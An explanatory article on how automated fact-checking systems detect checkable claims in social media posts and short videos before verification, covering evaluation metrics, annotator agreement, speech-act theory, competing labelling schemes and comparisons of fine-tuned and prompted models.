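# Claim detection before fact-checking: how automated systems separate social media posts that inform from posts that entertain

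## What the filter does and why it comes before fact-checking

Automated fact-checking uses software to find factual statements in public speech and writing, look for evidence about them and judge whether they are true. Most systems begin with claim detection, which decides whether a post, or a sentence in it, contains a checkable claim, meaning a statement that somebody presents as true and that outside evidence could support or refute. Only posts that pass this filter go on to verification, which compares the claim with evidence.

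Without a filter, a fact-checking system can mistake song lyrics for factual claims. *ViMGuard* (Kan, Kan and Nabulsi, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a children's video that plays "London Bridge is falling down". A system that uses only the transcript passes those words to a language model, which finds that the bridge is standing and reports misinformation. The verdict is correct if the sentence is read literally, but nobody in the video was claiming that the bridge was falling, so better evidence about the bridge would not fix the mistake. A current language model would probably recognise this rhyme from its words alone, but an obscure song or a line of film dialogue is harder to recognise.

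### One post from collection to action

A speaker in a short video might say that 10,000 immigrants arrive daily. *ViClaim* (Giedemann, von Däniken and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled video transcripts, uses this sentence as a clear example of a claim worth checking.

Fact-checkers first have to collect the material. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that licenses its software to other organisations, gathers it from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media and splits it into single sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. Video takes more work, because the claim may be in the speech, in the on-screen text or in neither. *ShortCheck* (Vatndal and Setty, 2025) shows a TikTok video whose on-screen text claims that someone filmed "the missile in the Beirut blast", but whose soundtrack yields only the Arabic for "it's a shame", so a transcript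 would miss the claim.

Claim detection comes next. The sentence about immigrants passes because migration statistics could support or contradict it. Another line from *ViClaim*, "Don't ever use the word smart with me", fails because it is a threat and asserts nothing. At Full Fact, this kind of labelling cuts the daily volume from hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands, partly by removing predictions, which nobody can verify yet.

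The remaining claims still differ in check-worthiness, meaning whether a checkable claim matters enough to the public to deserve a fact-check. Vatndal and Setty's system, ShortCheck, looks for potential public harm in politics, health and society, and leaves out celebrity gossip and sport. By that standard, a footballer's transfer fee is checkable but not check-worthy. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) object that judgements of importance vary between institutions and regions and change over time, so they prefer to ask only whether a claim is checkable. In practice, a single score often covers both checkability and check-worthiness.

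Many pipelines then look for an earlier fact-check of the same claim and, if they find none, search for evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes the simplest version of the remaining steps. A retriever picks the documents most relevant to the claim from a collection, and a verifier takes the claim and those documents and returns one of three labels, "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". Some systems also write an explanation. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a series of shared research tasks on fact-checking, reports that the 2026 task required a whole article with citations.

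The immigration claim would be hard to verify, though, because it doesn't specify which country the ten thousand people entered, over which months, or who was counted. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) compares automated pipelines with the nine-stage routine of professional fact-checkers and finds that the pipelines largely omit the work of fixing the population, period and measure that make a claim checkable. A verdict can then rest on an interpretation that nobody chose or wrote down.

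What happens next depends on who runs the system. Full Fact's software produces a ranked list, and people do the verification. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) says of its generative models, "We never ask it 'Is this claim true?'" Platforms can also restrict or remove posts. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes using multimodal language models (language models that also take images, video or audio as input) to extract claims from videos, which moderators then assess or send to outside fact-checkers. TikTok may keep a video out of its For You feed, the stream of recommended videos, while fact-checkers review it, according to the company's *Combating harmful misinformation*. An accurate video stays up and remains eligible for the feed. TikTok removes or limits the reach of harmful misinformation that breaks its rules,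 and it may label a video that fact-checkers cannot verify and keep it out of the feed.

Meta's rules are similar. Under its *Fact-Checked Misinformation* policy, Meta labels posts that fact-checkers rate false and reduces their distribution, but removes misinformation only when it adds to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm. The policy also allows Meta to show a post lower in the feed when software predicts that it is misinformation, so a post can lose much of its audience before any review. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in early 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), it is now testing Community Notes, a system in which users supply the context, as a possible replacement in 16 Latin American countries.

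### Two reasons to filter first

The first reason to filter before fact-checking is to save resources. Li and colleagues point out that evidence search and verification use a lot of resources at scale, so it helps to discard anything that needs neither. On a test set of around 700 short videos, Kan, Kan and Nabulsi's two-part system made 283 calls to a language model or an article database, while text fact-checkers without a filter made 734. The count leaves out the computing that the filter itself needs, but a small classifier needs much less than a search followed by a large model.

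Human verification is even scarcer. Full Fact (2025) says its team can go through only "a tiny fraction" of what politicians, newspapers and social media users put out. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026. Over the previous year, more than 30 had stopped posting and only 10 had started.

The second reason to filter first is to keep entertainment, such as the nursery rhyme, away from a verifier that would take it literally. This is a different job from saving work, and a filter can do one well and the other badly. To save work, a system can rank sentences by topic and importance, regardless of whether the speaker meant them. To avoid literal readings, it has to estimate informative intent, the purpose of getting an audience to accept something as fact, whether or not it is true. The words alone may not reveal that purpose, so ViMGuard's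 filter uses pictures and non-verbal sound instead.

### Why short video needs the filter more than political debate does

Researchers developed much of claim detection on material where the speaker's intent was rarely in doubt. ClaimBuster, an influential early dataset, consists of 23,533 statements from US presidential debates. Candidates may lie in a debate, but their statements are seldom meant purely as entertainment, so the useful question was which of their many assertions to check.

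Kan and colleagues overstate the case when they say that nearly every post on news or discussion platforms makes an informative claim that needs checking. In PoliClaim, a set of sentences from political speeches and debates that Li and colleagues used, human annotators had marked 41 per cent of the training sentences as not verifiable. Tweets also include jokes, such as "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now", which refers to two cartoon characters. The difference from short video lies more in the kind of material the filter discards. In politics much of it is opinion and exhortation, which can often be recognised from the wording, whereas on TikTok a good deal of it is performance, which can use the same words as a news report.

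Comedy and dance may make up less of TikTok than its usual image suggests. For *What did Americans watch on TikTok?* (2025), researchers asked a representative sample of roughly 300 Americans for the last ten videos they had watched, then labelled about 3,000 of them. Comedy and dance together made up less than half. *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026) found that even in the two months before Germany's 2025 federal election, political content made up only about 5 per cent of the videos in 624 people's watch histories, and established news outlets about 1 per cent. Neither study counted checkable claims, which also turn up in videos about health, money or relationships. A filter for this feed still has to find a minority of serious claims among a large and varied mix of other content, and it cannot treat the whole feed as unserious.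 *TikTok Just Beat YouTube and Instagram as the Top News Source* (Small, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 43 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 regularly got news from TikTok that year.

In a video, a claim can also appear in more places. Venkatagiri, Schafer and Prochaska (2023), in *The Challenges of Studying Misinformation on Video-Sharing Platforms During Crises*, list the audio, on-screen text, subtitles, caption and comments, and add that some platforms let users name a sound and reuse it across many videos. They regard fact-checking as largely objective and judging a video's intent as much more subjective. If they are right, the filter has to make the more subjective judgment before fact-checking begins.

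### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 posts, of which 100 contain a serious checkable claim. The numbers here are invented.

| | Filter passes the post on | Filter drops the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious checkable claim | 80 | 20 (wrongly dropped) | 100 |
| No serious claim | 120 (wrongly passed) | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The filter makes an error when it sends a post with no serious claim to verification or drops a post that has one. Precision is the share of passed posts that contain a serious claim, here 80 out of 200, or 0.40. Recall is the share of posts with serious claims that the filter passed, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.53 here and stays low if either one is low. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 0.86, which is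 lower than the 0.90 a filter would score by dropping every post.

Most filters give each post a score and pass those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen post with a claim scores higher than a randomly chosen post without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

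Precision depends heavily on how common claims are, while AUROC does not. If the same filter received 1,000 posts, half of them containing claims, and its error rates stayed the same, it would pass 400 posts correctly and about 67 wrongly, raising its precision from 0.40 to 0.86. Precision measured on debate transcripts is therefore a poor predictor of how the same filter would perform on a video feed.

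F1 can also hide which kind of error a system makes. Vatndal and Setty tested ShortCheck on 254 TikTok videos from fact-checking websites and reported a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.58 for check-worthy videos. This means it found about 66 of the 114 check-worthy videos, missed 48 and wrongly flagged 14 others. On videos from Norwegian influencers, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.85. The F1 scores were similar, at 0.68 and 0.73, but most errors on the first set were missed check-worthy videos, while most on the second were videos wrongly flagged as check-worthy.

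All these measures treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree about them. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) notes that it suits projects with more than two annotators and missing labels. Suppose three posts in ten contain a claim. Two people labelling at random in that proportion would disagree on 42 per cent of posts. If real annotators disagree on 20 per cent, alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.52, even though they agree on 80 per cent of posts.

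Real projects report similar agreement. Giedemann and colleagues trained their annotators in workshops and paid them properly, but still got values between 0.415 and 0.522. They found that annotators disagreed mostly because several labels fitted the same sentence and people picked different ones. In *MM-Claims* (2022), a dataset of tweets with images, alpha was 0.53 and 0.57 when annotators judged only whether a tweet contained a claim, and fell to 0.39 and 0.47 when they also had to judge check-worthiness. Some of the errors counted against a filter are therefore cases on which careful people disagree.

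Another kind of mistake, the wrong flag, is a final verdict of misinformation on a post that does not deserve it. The filter's own scores do not measure this. If the filter wrongly passes the nursery rhyme, the rhyme is wrongly flagged only if the verifier then labels it false. If the verifier returns "not enough information", the only harm is wasted work. A post that the filter handled correctly can also be wrongly flagged, for instance when a speaker gives a true migration figure and the retriever returns statistics for another year. How many wrongly passed posts end up wrongly flagged depends on the verifier and the mix of posts.

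Fact-checkers can notice irrelevant posts that reach their queue, but a wrongly dropped post gets no second look. ViMGuard classifies every video that its filter drops as harmless, so if it dropped a false health claim set to a dance tune, the claim would get the same label as a nursery rhyme. To find such mistakes, someone has to go back and check a sample of the dropped posts.

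## What counts as a checkable claim

The example of 1,000 posts assumed somebody already knew which 100 contained a serious checkable claim. To find out, people read or watch the posts and apply written labelling rules, which differ between datasets. A filter trained on their labels learns these rules, including any gaps in them.

### Three questions inside one label

A label such as "claim" can refer to up to three properties of a post. Verifiable content means that the post contains a statement that outside evidence could support or refute. Commitment means that someone in the post presents that statement as true. Check-worthiness means that the statement matters enough to the public. A checkable claim needs both verifiable content and commitment.

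A statement can be verifiable, sincere or important without being all three. "I was Governor of Georgia for four years", a line from a US presidential debate, is verifiable and sincere, but hardly anyone would want it checked. "We need to cut the business tax rate in America", from the same debates, is sincere and about an important subject, but it is a recommendation, so no evidence could show it to be false. A film character who announces that the city's reservoir is poisoned says something verifiable that would matter a great deal in real life, but nobody is really asserting it.

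Whether a sentence is checkable can depend on how a reader interprets it. Giedemann and colleagues list "Brexit has failed" among the sentences that divided their annotators, because it looks like a factual claim but could equally be a political opinion. *AFaCTA* (2024), a method for labelling factual claims with language models, handles such sentences by having models generate arguments for and against the statement being verifiable. Another model evaluates the arguments twice, the second time in reverse order, because models tend to favour an argument based on where it appears. In a separate step, a model extracts the factual part of a sentence that mixes fact with opinion and assesses whether it can be verified. The method adds up the votes from three steps, including these two, and counts a sentence as a factual claim if it gets more than 1.5 out of 3.

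Definitions of a checkable claim pay much less attention to commitment, or whether the speaker means what they say. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), which labels hate speech, defines a check-worthy message as one that contains a verifiable assertion and could affect or interest the public. The word "assertion" implies that the speaker means it, but annotators have no label for a factual-sounding statement that nobody means. *MultiCW* (2026) describes check-worthiness as a continuum but divides it into two classes for practical reasons. To qualify, a claim need only be significant, controversial, influential or from a prominent source, and none of these criteria depends on whether the speaker is serious.

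*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) treats more of the questions separately. Annotators give each claim a check-worthiness score, a type (such as a quantity, a prediction or a personal experience) and a "factuality profile". The profile records whose claim it is, how certain that source is, and whether the source affirms or denies it, which comes close to recording commitment. However, annotators have had little need to separate claims from performances such as comedy sketches, because these are rare in parliament.

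### One sentence in a news clip, a skit and a song

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three things that people do when they speak. The locutionary act is uttering words with a particular meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, asking or informing. The perlocutionary act is the effect the speaker has by uttering them, such as persuading or alarming someone. "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or a description of the scenery, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

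In these terms, verifiable content belongs to the locutionary act and commitment to the illocutionary act. Informative intent differs slightly from both because it is the aim of producing belief, which is a perlocutionary effect. It usually accompanies assertion, but a campaigner can also stage an invented scene to change what people believe about the world.

Austin left performances out of his main account. He noted that words spoken by an actor or used in a poem are "not serious" in a special way, and he put quotation and recitation in the same group. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a *New York Times* report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel. The reporter makes an assertion, which commits her to its truth and to believing it. She must also be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and it should not be obvious to everyone. Murdoch's sentences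 are just as literal, but she takes on none of these obligations.

Searle concludes that a novelist pretends to make assertions but, unlike someone who impersonates Richard Nixon to get past the Secret Service, does not intend to deceive anyone. Shared conventions suspend the usual obligations of making an assertion without changing what the words mean. A liar does not invoke these conventions, so he takes on the obligation to believe what he says and breaks it. Lies are therefore assertions, and a filter should pass them on to fact-checkers.

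Suppose three videos contain the sentence "They're closing the hospital on Friday." A local reporter says it to camera in the first, an actor says it to another actor in the second, and it is a line in a song in the third. Searle tests what a speaker is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. If the hospital stays open, the reporter was wrong and should correct the report, but the actor has nothing to correct.

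The song may or may not make a checkable claim. If the town is imaginary, the singer is in the same position as the actor. If she is singing about a named hospital at a protest outside its gates, people could fairly complain if she got the facts wrong. Searle allows for such cases because he thinks a work of fiction can contain genuine assertions. His example is the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, which he takes to be Tolstoy's own view of happy and unhappy families in real life.

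All three videos could produce the same transcript. Searle holds that no grammatical or semantic property of a text makes it fiction, because whether it is fiction depends on the author's intentions. A text classifier can still work, since "Once upon a time" is excellent evidence of a story and most news reports sound like news reports. But when the words are identical, a system that processes only the words must give all three videos the same label. On platforms that let users reuse a sound, somebody might also dance to the reporter's voice. The words began as an assertion, but the dancer may be repeating it, mocking it or just keeping time.

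Philosophers still dispute whether storytelling is pretended assertion or a separate kind of speech act, a view Searle rejects. The dispute matters little for a filter, because on both accounts the actor has not asserted that the hospital will close. The lack of direct access to intentions is a more practical difficulty. Annotators and software have to infer them from costumes, laughter, music, the account name and other context, so a label for commitment is an informed guess.

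### Four sets of labelling rules

In *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020) sorted sentences from presidential debates into check-worthy factual, unimportant factual and non-factual to create the ClaimBuster dataset. Among the sentences on which their coders reached a clear majority, 24 per cent were check-worthy, 10 per cent unimportant and 66 per cent non-factual. Because these labels separate whether a sentence makes a factual claim from whether the claim is important, researchers can merge the two factual classes to get a dataset for claim detection.

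These labels don't separately record whether a speaker is committed to the truth of what they say. The coders' training examples include a candidate's complaint that pinning down Senator Obama's tax proposals was "like nailing Jell-O to the wall", which counts as non-factual because it is rhetorical. In Searle's terms, that remark is figurative but serious, while a story is often literal but not serious. A rule about rhetoric therefore doesn't help coders label a skit whose characters speak in plain factual sentences.

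*MM-Claims* starts from a dictionary definition of a claim as stating or asserting that something is the case, which implies commitment to its truth. However, its annotators judged whether a tweet and its image contained something "factually-verifiable", using cues such as names, places, numbers and laws, all of which can also appear in a joke tweet.

In ViClaim, Giedemann and colleagues gave each sentence in a video transcript one or more of three labels, "fact, check-worthy", "fact, not check-worthy" and "opinion", or none of them. They put jokes under "fact, not check-worthy", together with personal experiences and statements that nobody can verify. The label can therefore mean that evidence is unavailable, that the public has no interest in the claim or that the speaker was joking. The difference may not matter to a fact-checker deciding what to skip, but someone training a filter to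 recognise unserious speech needs to know which sentences are jokes and cannot tell from the labels.

The schemes also treat opinions and predictions differently. *MM-Claims* counts an opinion as a claim if it contains something verifiable, and it includes verifiable predictions. ViClaim classifies predictions as opinions. It allows two labels on one sentence, so a sentence that accuses politicians of lying and getting rich at the expense of ordinary Americans is both an opinion and a check-worthy fact. ClaimBuster allows only one label. Its coders learned to mark a sentence as check-worthy if it combined an opinion with a fact worth checking, and to treat promises as non-factual.

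Definitions differ most on importance. ClaimBuster's coders considered whether the general public would want to know if a statement was true. In *MM-Claims*, a claim is check-worthy if it is harmful, is urgent or breaking news, or refers to up-to-date official information. News about prominent people, including celebrities, qualifies. Vatndal and Setty, who drew on the guidelines of the Norwegian fact-checker Faktisk.no, exclude celebrity gossip, sport and advertisements from ShortCheck's check-worthy class. In *MM-Claims*, "harmful" describes a statement that attacks a person, group, organisation or country, whereas in ShortCheck it covers potential harm to the public.

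An invented example shows how these differences affect a single post. In a video, a woman making breakfast says, "I stopped taking my blood pressure tablets in March, and celery juice has kept it normal ever since." She ends with a discount code for a juicer. The table applies each scheme's written rules to the video or, for *MM-Claims*, to a tweet with the same words and a photograph.

| Scheme | What gets a label | Likely label | Reason |
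|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | Sentence | Unimportant factual or check-worthy factual | The sentence is minor if the coder hears autobiography and important if the coder hears a claim about treatment |
| *MM-Claims* | Tweet with image | Not a claim, or claim but not check-worthy | Outsiders can't verify her readings; the general claim about celery juice is verifiable, but it attacks nobody and isn't news |
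| ViClaim | Sentence | Fact, not check-worthy | It is a personal experience |
| ShortCheck | Whole video | Not check-worthy | The discount code makes it an advertisement; without the code, the health risk would probably make it check-worthy |

The ShortCheck result is the most worrying because the system's advertising filter overrides every other signal, so a discount code could remove a serious and possibly dangerous health claim from the queue. Excluding advertisements makes sense if the aim is to spare fact-checkers from reviewing product slogans. But advertisers usually want people to believe their claims, so the fact that a post is an advertisement is no evidence that it lacks informative intent.

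### How far annotators agree

If a task has clear rules, trained people who apply them separately should mostly agree. The alpha values show where they don't. These values are only roughly comparable across datasets, because the labels and the mix of posts differ.

Annotators for *MM-Claims* agreed less when they had to choose between no claim, a claim that was not check-worthy and a check-worthy claim than when they only had to decide whether there was a claim. Alpha was 0.14 lower for the nine graduate students from outside the research group, who labelled the training tweets, and 0.10 lower for the four researchers from the group, who labelled the test tweets. Expertise seems to have helped a little, more with judging check-worthiness than with spotting claims, but the two groups labelled different tweets.

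Three people labelled each tweet, so they could all give different answers to the three-way question. When they did, the researchers chose "claim but not check-worthy", since two of the three had seen a claim. That is a reasonable compromise, but it had a large effect on that class, which has 592 tweets with these cases included and 308 after the researchers removed tweets without a majority on this question or a similar one about the image. Nearly half of the class consisted of tweets on which the annotators had split, and a model trained on it learns to treat disputed cases as unimportant claims.

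For ViClaim, Giedemann and colleagues also compared each annotator's labels with reference labels that two of the researchers had agreed on for 833 sentences. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers and corrects for chance. Across the three groups of four annotators, average kappa was 0.57 to 0.70 for sentences with no label, 0.51 to 0.64 for check-worthy facts, and only 0.35 to 0.42 for facts that were not check-worthy. Annotators were least consistent with this last label, which combines jokes, personal experiences and unverifiable statements, and the models trained on the data also did worst on it.

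Agreement was far lower in an earlier trial in which annotators marked the exact words of each claim. Alpha fell below 0.2, less than half its value for whole sentences, and the researchers gave up the approach. Some of the disagreement was about where a claim begins and ends. Given "He says crime has doubled since the border opened", one annotator might mark "crime has doubled" and another the whole sentence, though both have noticed the same claim. Labelling whole sentences hides such differences, but it sometimes puts several claims under one label. ShortCheck gives a whole video a single label, which hides even more. Vatndal and Setty call check-worthiness in TikTok videos inherently subjective and report no agreement figure.

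ClaimBuster looks more reliable, but Arslan and colleagues report how well coders matched experts rather than an alpha. They mixed in screening sentences on which three experts had already agreed, and scored the coders against them. Confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one carried a penalty more than three times as large as any other mistake. Of 405 participants, 101 qualified as top-quality, and these got only 5 per cent of the screening sentences wrong. That rate is low partly because coders qualified by doing well on those same sentences, and sentences on which experts agree are probably easier than most. The coders' most common mistake was to mark an unimportant fact as check-worthy, which again suggests that importance is the harder judgement.

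The coders could also skip a sentence if they weren't sure. Even in political debate, where hardly anyone is performing fiction, 21 per cent of the sentences were skipped by at least one top-quality coder. None of the four projects measured agreement on commitment separately, so their figures can't show how often people would agree that the speaker in a short video is serious.

### Keeping the disagreement in the label

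The usual way to handle disagreement is to take a majority vote and train the filter as if the answer were certain. Giedemann and colleagues instead used soft labels, which are numbers between 0 and 1. A statistical model called MACE first gives each annotator a trust score, an estimate of how reliable that person is, and the researchers scale the four scores so that they add up to 1. The soft label for a category is the sum of the scores of the annotators who chose it:

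soft label = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

Here w is an annotator's trust score, and a is 1 if that annotator chose the category and 0 otherwise. Suppose four annotators with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 label "Brexit has failed". The first chooses opinion, the second and fourth choose "fact, not check-worthy", and the third chooses both. Opinion gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and "fact, not check-worthy" gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The values can total more than 1 because a sentence may belong to several categories.

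The training loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability matches the soft label. The model therefore learns to predict 0.6 for a sentence like this one, and its score reflects some of the annotators' uncertainty. Whoever runs the filter can then send posts with middling scores to a person.

One weakness of the weighting, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it assumes a reliable annotator is reliable in every context. Someone who knows gaming slang may be the only person to recognise a joke in a video about *League of Legends*, yet have a low trust score because of mistakes on migration. Soft labels also can't fix a category that combines different things. If all four annotators correctly mark a joke as "fact, not check-worthy", that category gets a label of 1, the maximum confidence, but the model still doesn't learn that it was a joke.

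### Posts that inform and entertain

Many posts have more than one purpose. A comedy news host might say, "The council has cut the library budget by 40 per cent, so the new librarian is a pigeon." Searle's test separates the claim about the budget from the joke about the pigeon. If the cut was really 4 per cent, the host has made a mistake, but the audience isn't meant to believe the part about the pigeon. The joke depends on the audience believing the budget figure.

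Infotainment presents factual material as entertainment and mixes the two purposes over longer stretches. A video about Pompeii may have a narrator who states when Vesuvius erupted and actors who perform invented conversations between people running away. In lifestyle videos, the checkable claim may be a passing remark. People may watch a breakfast video for the kitchen and the routine and still come away with the idea that celery juice can replace blood pressure tablets. A filter that has to label such a video either informative or entertaining will mislabel part of it either way.

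Splitting posts into sentences helps with the comedy host and the Pompeii video, but not with every case. Searle points out that a work of fiction can convey a serious message that none of its sentences states. A skit in which every vaccinated character collapses may not assert anything in its dialogue, yet its author may well want viewers to conclude that vaccines are dangerous. To catch that message, a filter has to assess the purpose of the whole post as well as its sentences.

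*Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to record several purposes at once. The researchers used language models to infer how readers would probably understand 6,140 stories from Reddit. They labelled the overall goal of a post, such as persuading or giving emotional support, separately from the purpose of the story inside it, and allowed more than one label for each. The labels can therefore record that a post meant to persuade contains a funny story.

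The most common purpose of the stories was to justify or challenge a belief, at 40 per cent, while entertaining accounted for 10 per cent. Much everyday storytelling thus seems to be an attempt to change somebody's mind, which is a reason not to treat a post as harmless just because it tells a story. These figures come from a model's labels of the intentions readers would probably see in written English posts, so they may not apply to short video. In the same study, Reddit's forum for funny posts often covered the same events as its news and politics forums, but in a lighthearted way, so topic alone would be a poor guide to purpose there.

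Allowing several purposes also changes the arithmetic of a classifier. A model that must choose between "inform" and "entertain" typically gives each a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(inform) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a is the raw score for informing and b the raw score for entertaining. When the two probabilities must sum to 1, a score of 2 for a and 0 for b gives "inform" a probability of 0.88. If music and jokes raise b to 3, that probability falls to 0.27, although the evidence that the post informs has not changed. If each purpose has its own yes-or-no output, the probability of "inform" is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵃ), which stays at 0.88 because it doesn't depend on b. The filter can then pass every post with a high score for informing, including those that also entertain.

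A model with separate outputs for "inform" and "entertain" may still not judge the two independently. If nearly all the funny videos in the training data lack the "inform" label, the model will learn to treat jokes as evidence against informing, and the raw score a will fall as well. Annotators need to see enough comedy news and chatty health advice, and to be free to apply both labels. The filter will also pass more posts that are partly jokes, so it has to mark which statements the verifier should check. Otherwise the verifier may look for evidence about the jokes.

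## Finding claims in text and transcripts

Text-based claim detectors usually classify one sentence at a time. For a video, they process only the transcript, not the images or audio.

### From speech to a decision

The classifier that Giedemann and colleagues built for ViClaim follows the usual steps. Speech-recognition software turns the soundtrack into text, and a second program splits the text into sentences, between nine and ten per video on average. Mistakes in either step affect all later steps. Some early ViClaim transcripts lacked most of the speech or were in the wrong language. The researchers had too many videos to check each transcript themselves, so they relied on annotators to report the bad ones.

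A sentence on its own is often too vague to classify. Suppose a speaker says, "The new clinic opened in March. Waiting times have doubled since then." To classify the second sentence, the program gives the model the whole transcript followed by a copy of that sentence. The model can use the transcript to work out what "since then" refers to, and the copy shows which sentence to label. *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale* (Amatya and Setty, 2026) describes a different method used at the fact-checking company Factiverse. A small language model first rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example as "Waiting times at the new clinic have doubled since March." The classifier then needs less text, but a mistake in the rewriting becomes part of the claim.

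The classifier is a transformer, a neural network that interprets each word in light of the other words in its input. Giedemann and colleagues took four transformers already trained on large amounts of general text and fine-tuned them, which means training them further, on labelled sentences. The smallest, XLM-RoBERTa-large, has about 550 million parameters, and the largest have 7 billion. For each sentence, the model outputs a separate probability for each label, for example 0.62 for "fact, check-worthy", 0.20 for "fact, not check-worthy" and 0.35 for "opinion". Each label has its own threshold, and the sentence gets every label whose probability reaches it.

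### Where to put the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is a common default, but it may not suit a particular model or purpose. Giedemann and colleagues instead used Youden's J statistic, which they calculated on data that they had kept out of training:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is recall, and the false positive rate is the share of sentences that are not check-worthy but that the filter passes. A filter that passes everything has a J of 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect filter has a J of 1. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 sentences are check-worthy.

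| Threshold | Check-worthy sentences passed (of 100) | Other sentences passed (of 900) | J | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 270 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 18 | 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

J is highest at a threshold of 0.5 and F1 at 0.7. Missing one claim lowers J by 1/100, while wrongly passing one non-claim lowers it by 1/900, so a missed claim counts nine times as much. If only one sentence in 100 were a claim, it would count 99 times as much. A strong preference for catching claims may suit a filter whose misses nobody reviews, but the ratio comes from the mix of sentences, not from an estimate of the harm each error does. An operator who has such an estimate can set the threshold from it directly. Factiverse builds in a preference for catching claims during training by giving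 check-worthy sentences five times the weight of other sentences.

### From debate sentences to language models

Early systems such as ClaimBuster applied conventional machine learning to sentences from political debates. From 2018, the CheckThat! competitions gave research teams shared data for comparing their methods, including debates and, later, tweets. *RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) traces how the entries changed. Some early teams used recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, but transformers have dominated since 2020. By 2023, teams were also prompting large language models, giving them instructions and perhaps a few examples without training them further. The 2024 winners fine-tuned eight open language models.

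Fine-tuned entries consistently beat prompted ones in these competitions, according to *When Hate Meets Facts*. But Majer and Šnajder (2024), cited in the same paper, found that prompts based on the annotators' guidelines could match fine-tuned models on most of their datasets. Giedemann and colleagues had less success with prompts. The best of the three commercial models they prompted, which included Grok 2, had an F1 of 0.78 for check-worthy facts, against 0.90 for the best fine-tuned model. For facts that were not check-worthy, the scores were 0.56 and 0.78.

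### How fine-tuned and prompted models compare in 2026

Fine-tuned models did much better than language models given only instructions in *MultiCW*, which has 123,722 samples in 16 languages. *MultiCW* balances check-worthy samples against others, and "noisy" text, such as social media posts, against "structured" text, such as news. Two fine-tuned transformers reached about 92 per cent accuracy. The best of the 15 models given only instructions, Nemotron-4 340B, reached 79 per cent. In four languages absent from the training data, the two fine-tuned models scored 81 and 87 per cent.

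Part of that gap may come from how the researchers balanced the dataset. Their sources lacked structured text that was not check-worthy, so they used Wikipedia sentences for that category, while much of the check-worthy structured text came from fact-checking articles. A fine-tuned model could therefore do well by recognising Wikipedia's style, which a prompted model had no chance to learn. In 11 of the 16 languages, the sources also lacked noisy posts that were not check-worthy, so the researchers translated English ones, and a model could have learned to spot translations.

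The results are consistent with such shortcuts but don't prove them. The two fine-tuned models scored about 97 per cent on structured text and 87 per cent on noisy text. They scored lowest, about 80 per cent, in Arabic, which had plenty of original noisy posts of both kinds. The researchers themselves attribute the variation to differences in how languages express claims.

Two Factiverse studies compared the company's own fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and reached opposite results on English text. The first is by Amatya and Setty, and the second is *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026).

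| English test data | Measure | Fine-tuned model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factiverse's own data (first study) | Macro F1 | 0.905 | 0.618 | 0.689 |
| ClaimBuster, 2016 debates (second study) | Weighted F1 | 0.789 | 0.843 | 0.832 |
| CheckThat! 2024 (second study) | Weighted F1 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.855 |

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, while weighted F1 gives larger classes more influence, so scores should be compared only within a row.

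One likely reason for the reversal is that some models learned more about the labelling rule than others. In the first study, the fine-tuned model had trained on data from the same source as the test. The prompt for the other models in that study asked whether a text was "verifiable using a search engine" and gave "Apple's CEO is Tim Cook" as an example that should pass. A model that followed this instruction would pass many trivial facts. The second study's prompt described several levels of check-worthiness and gave an example of each.

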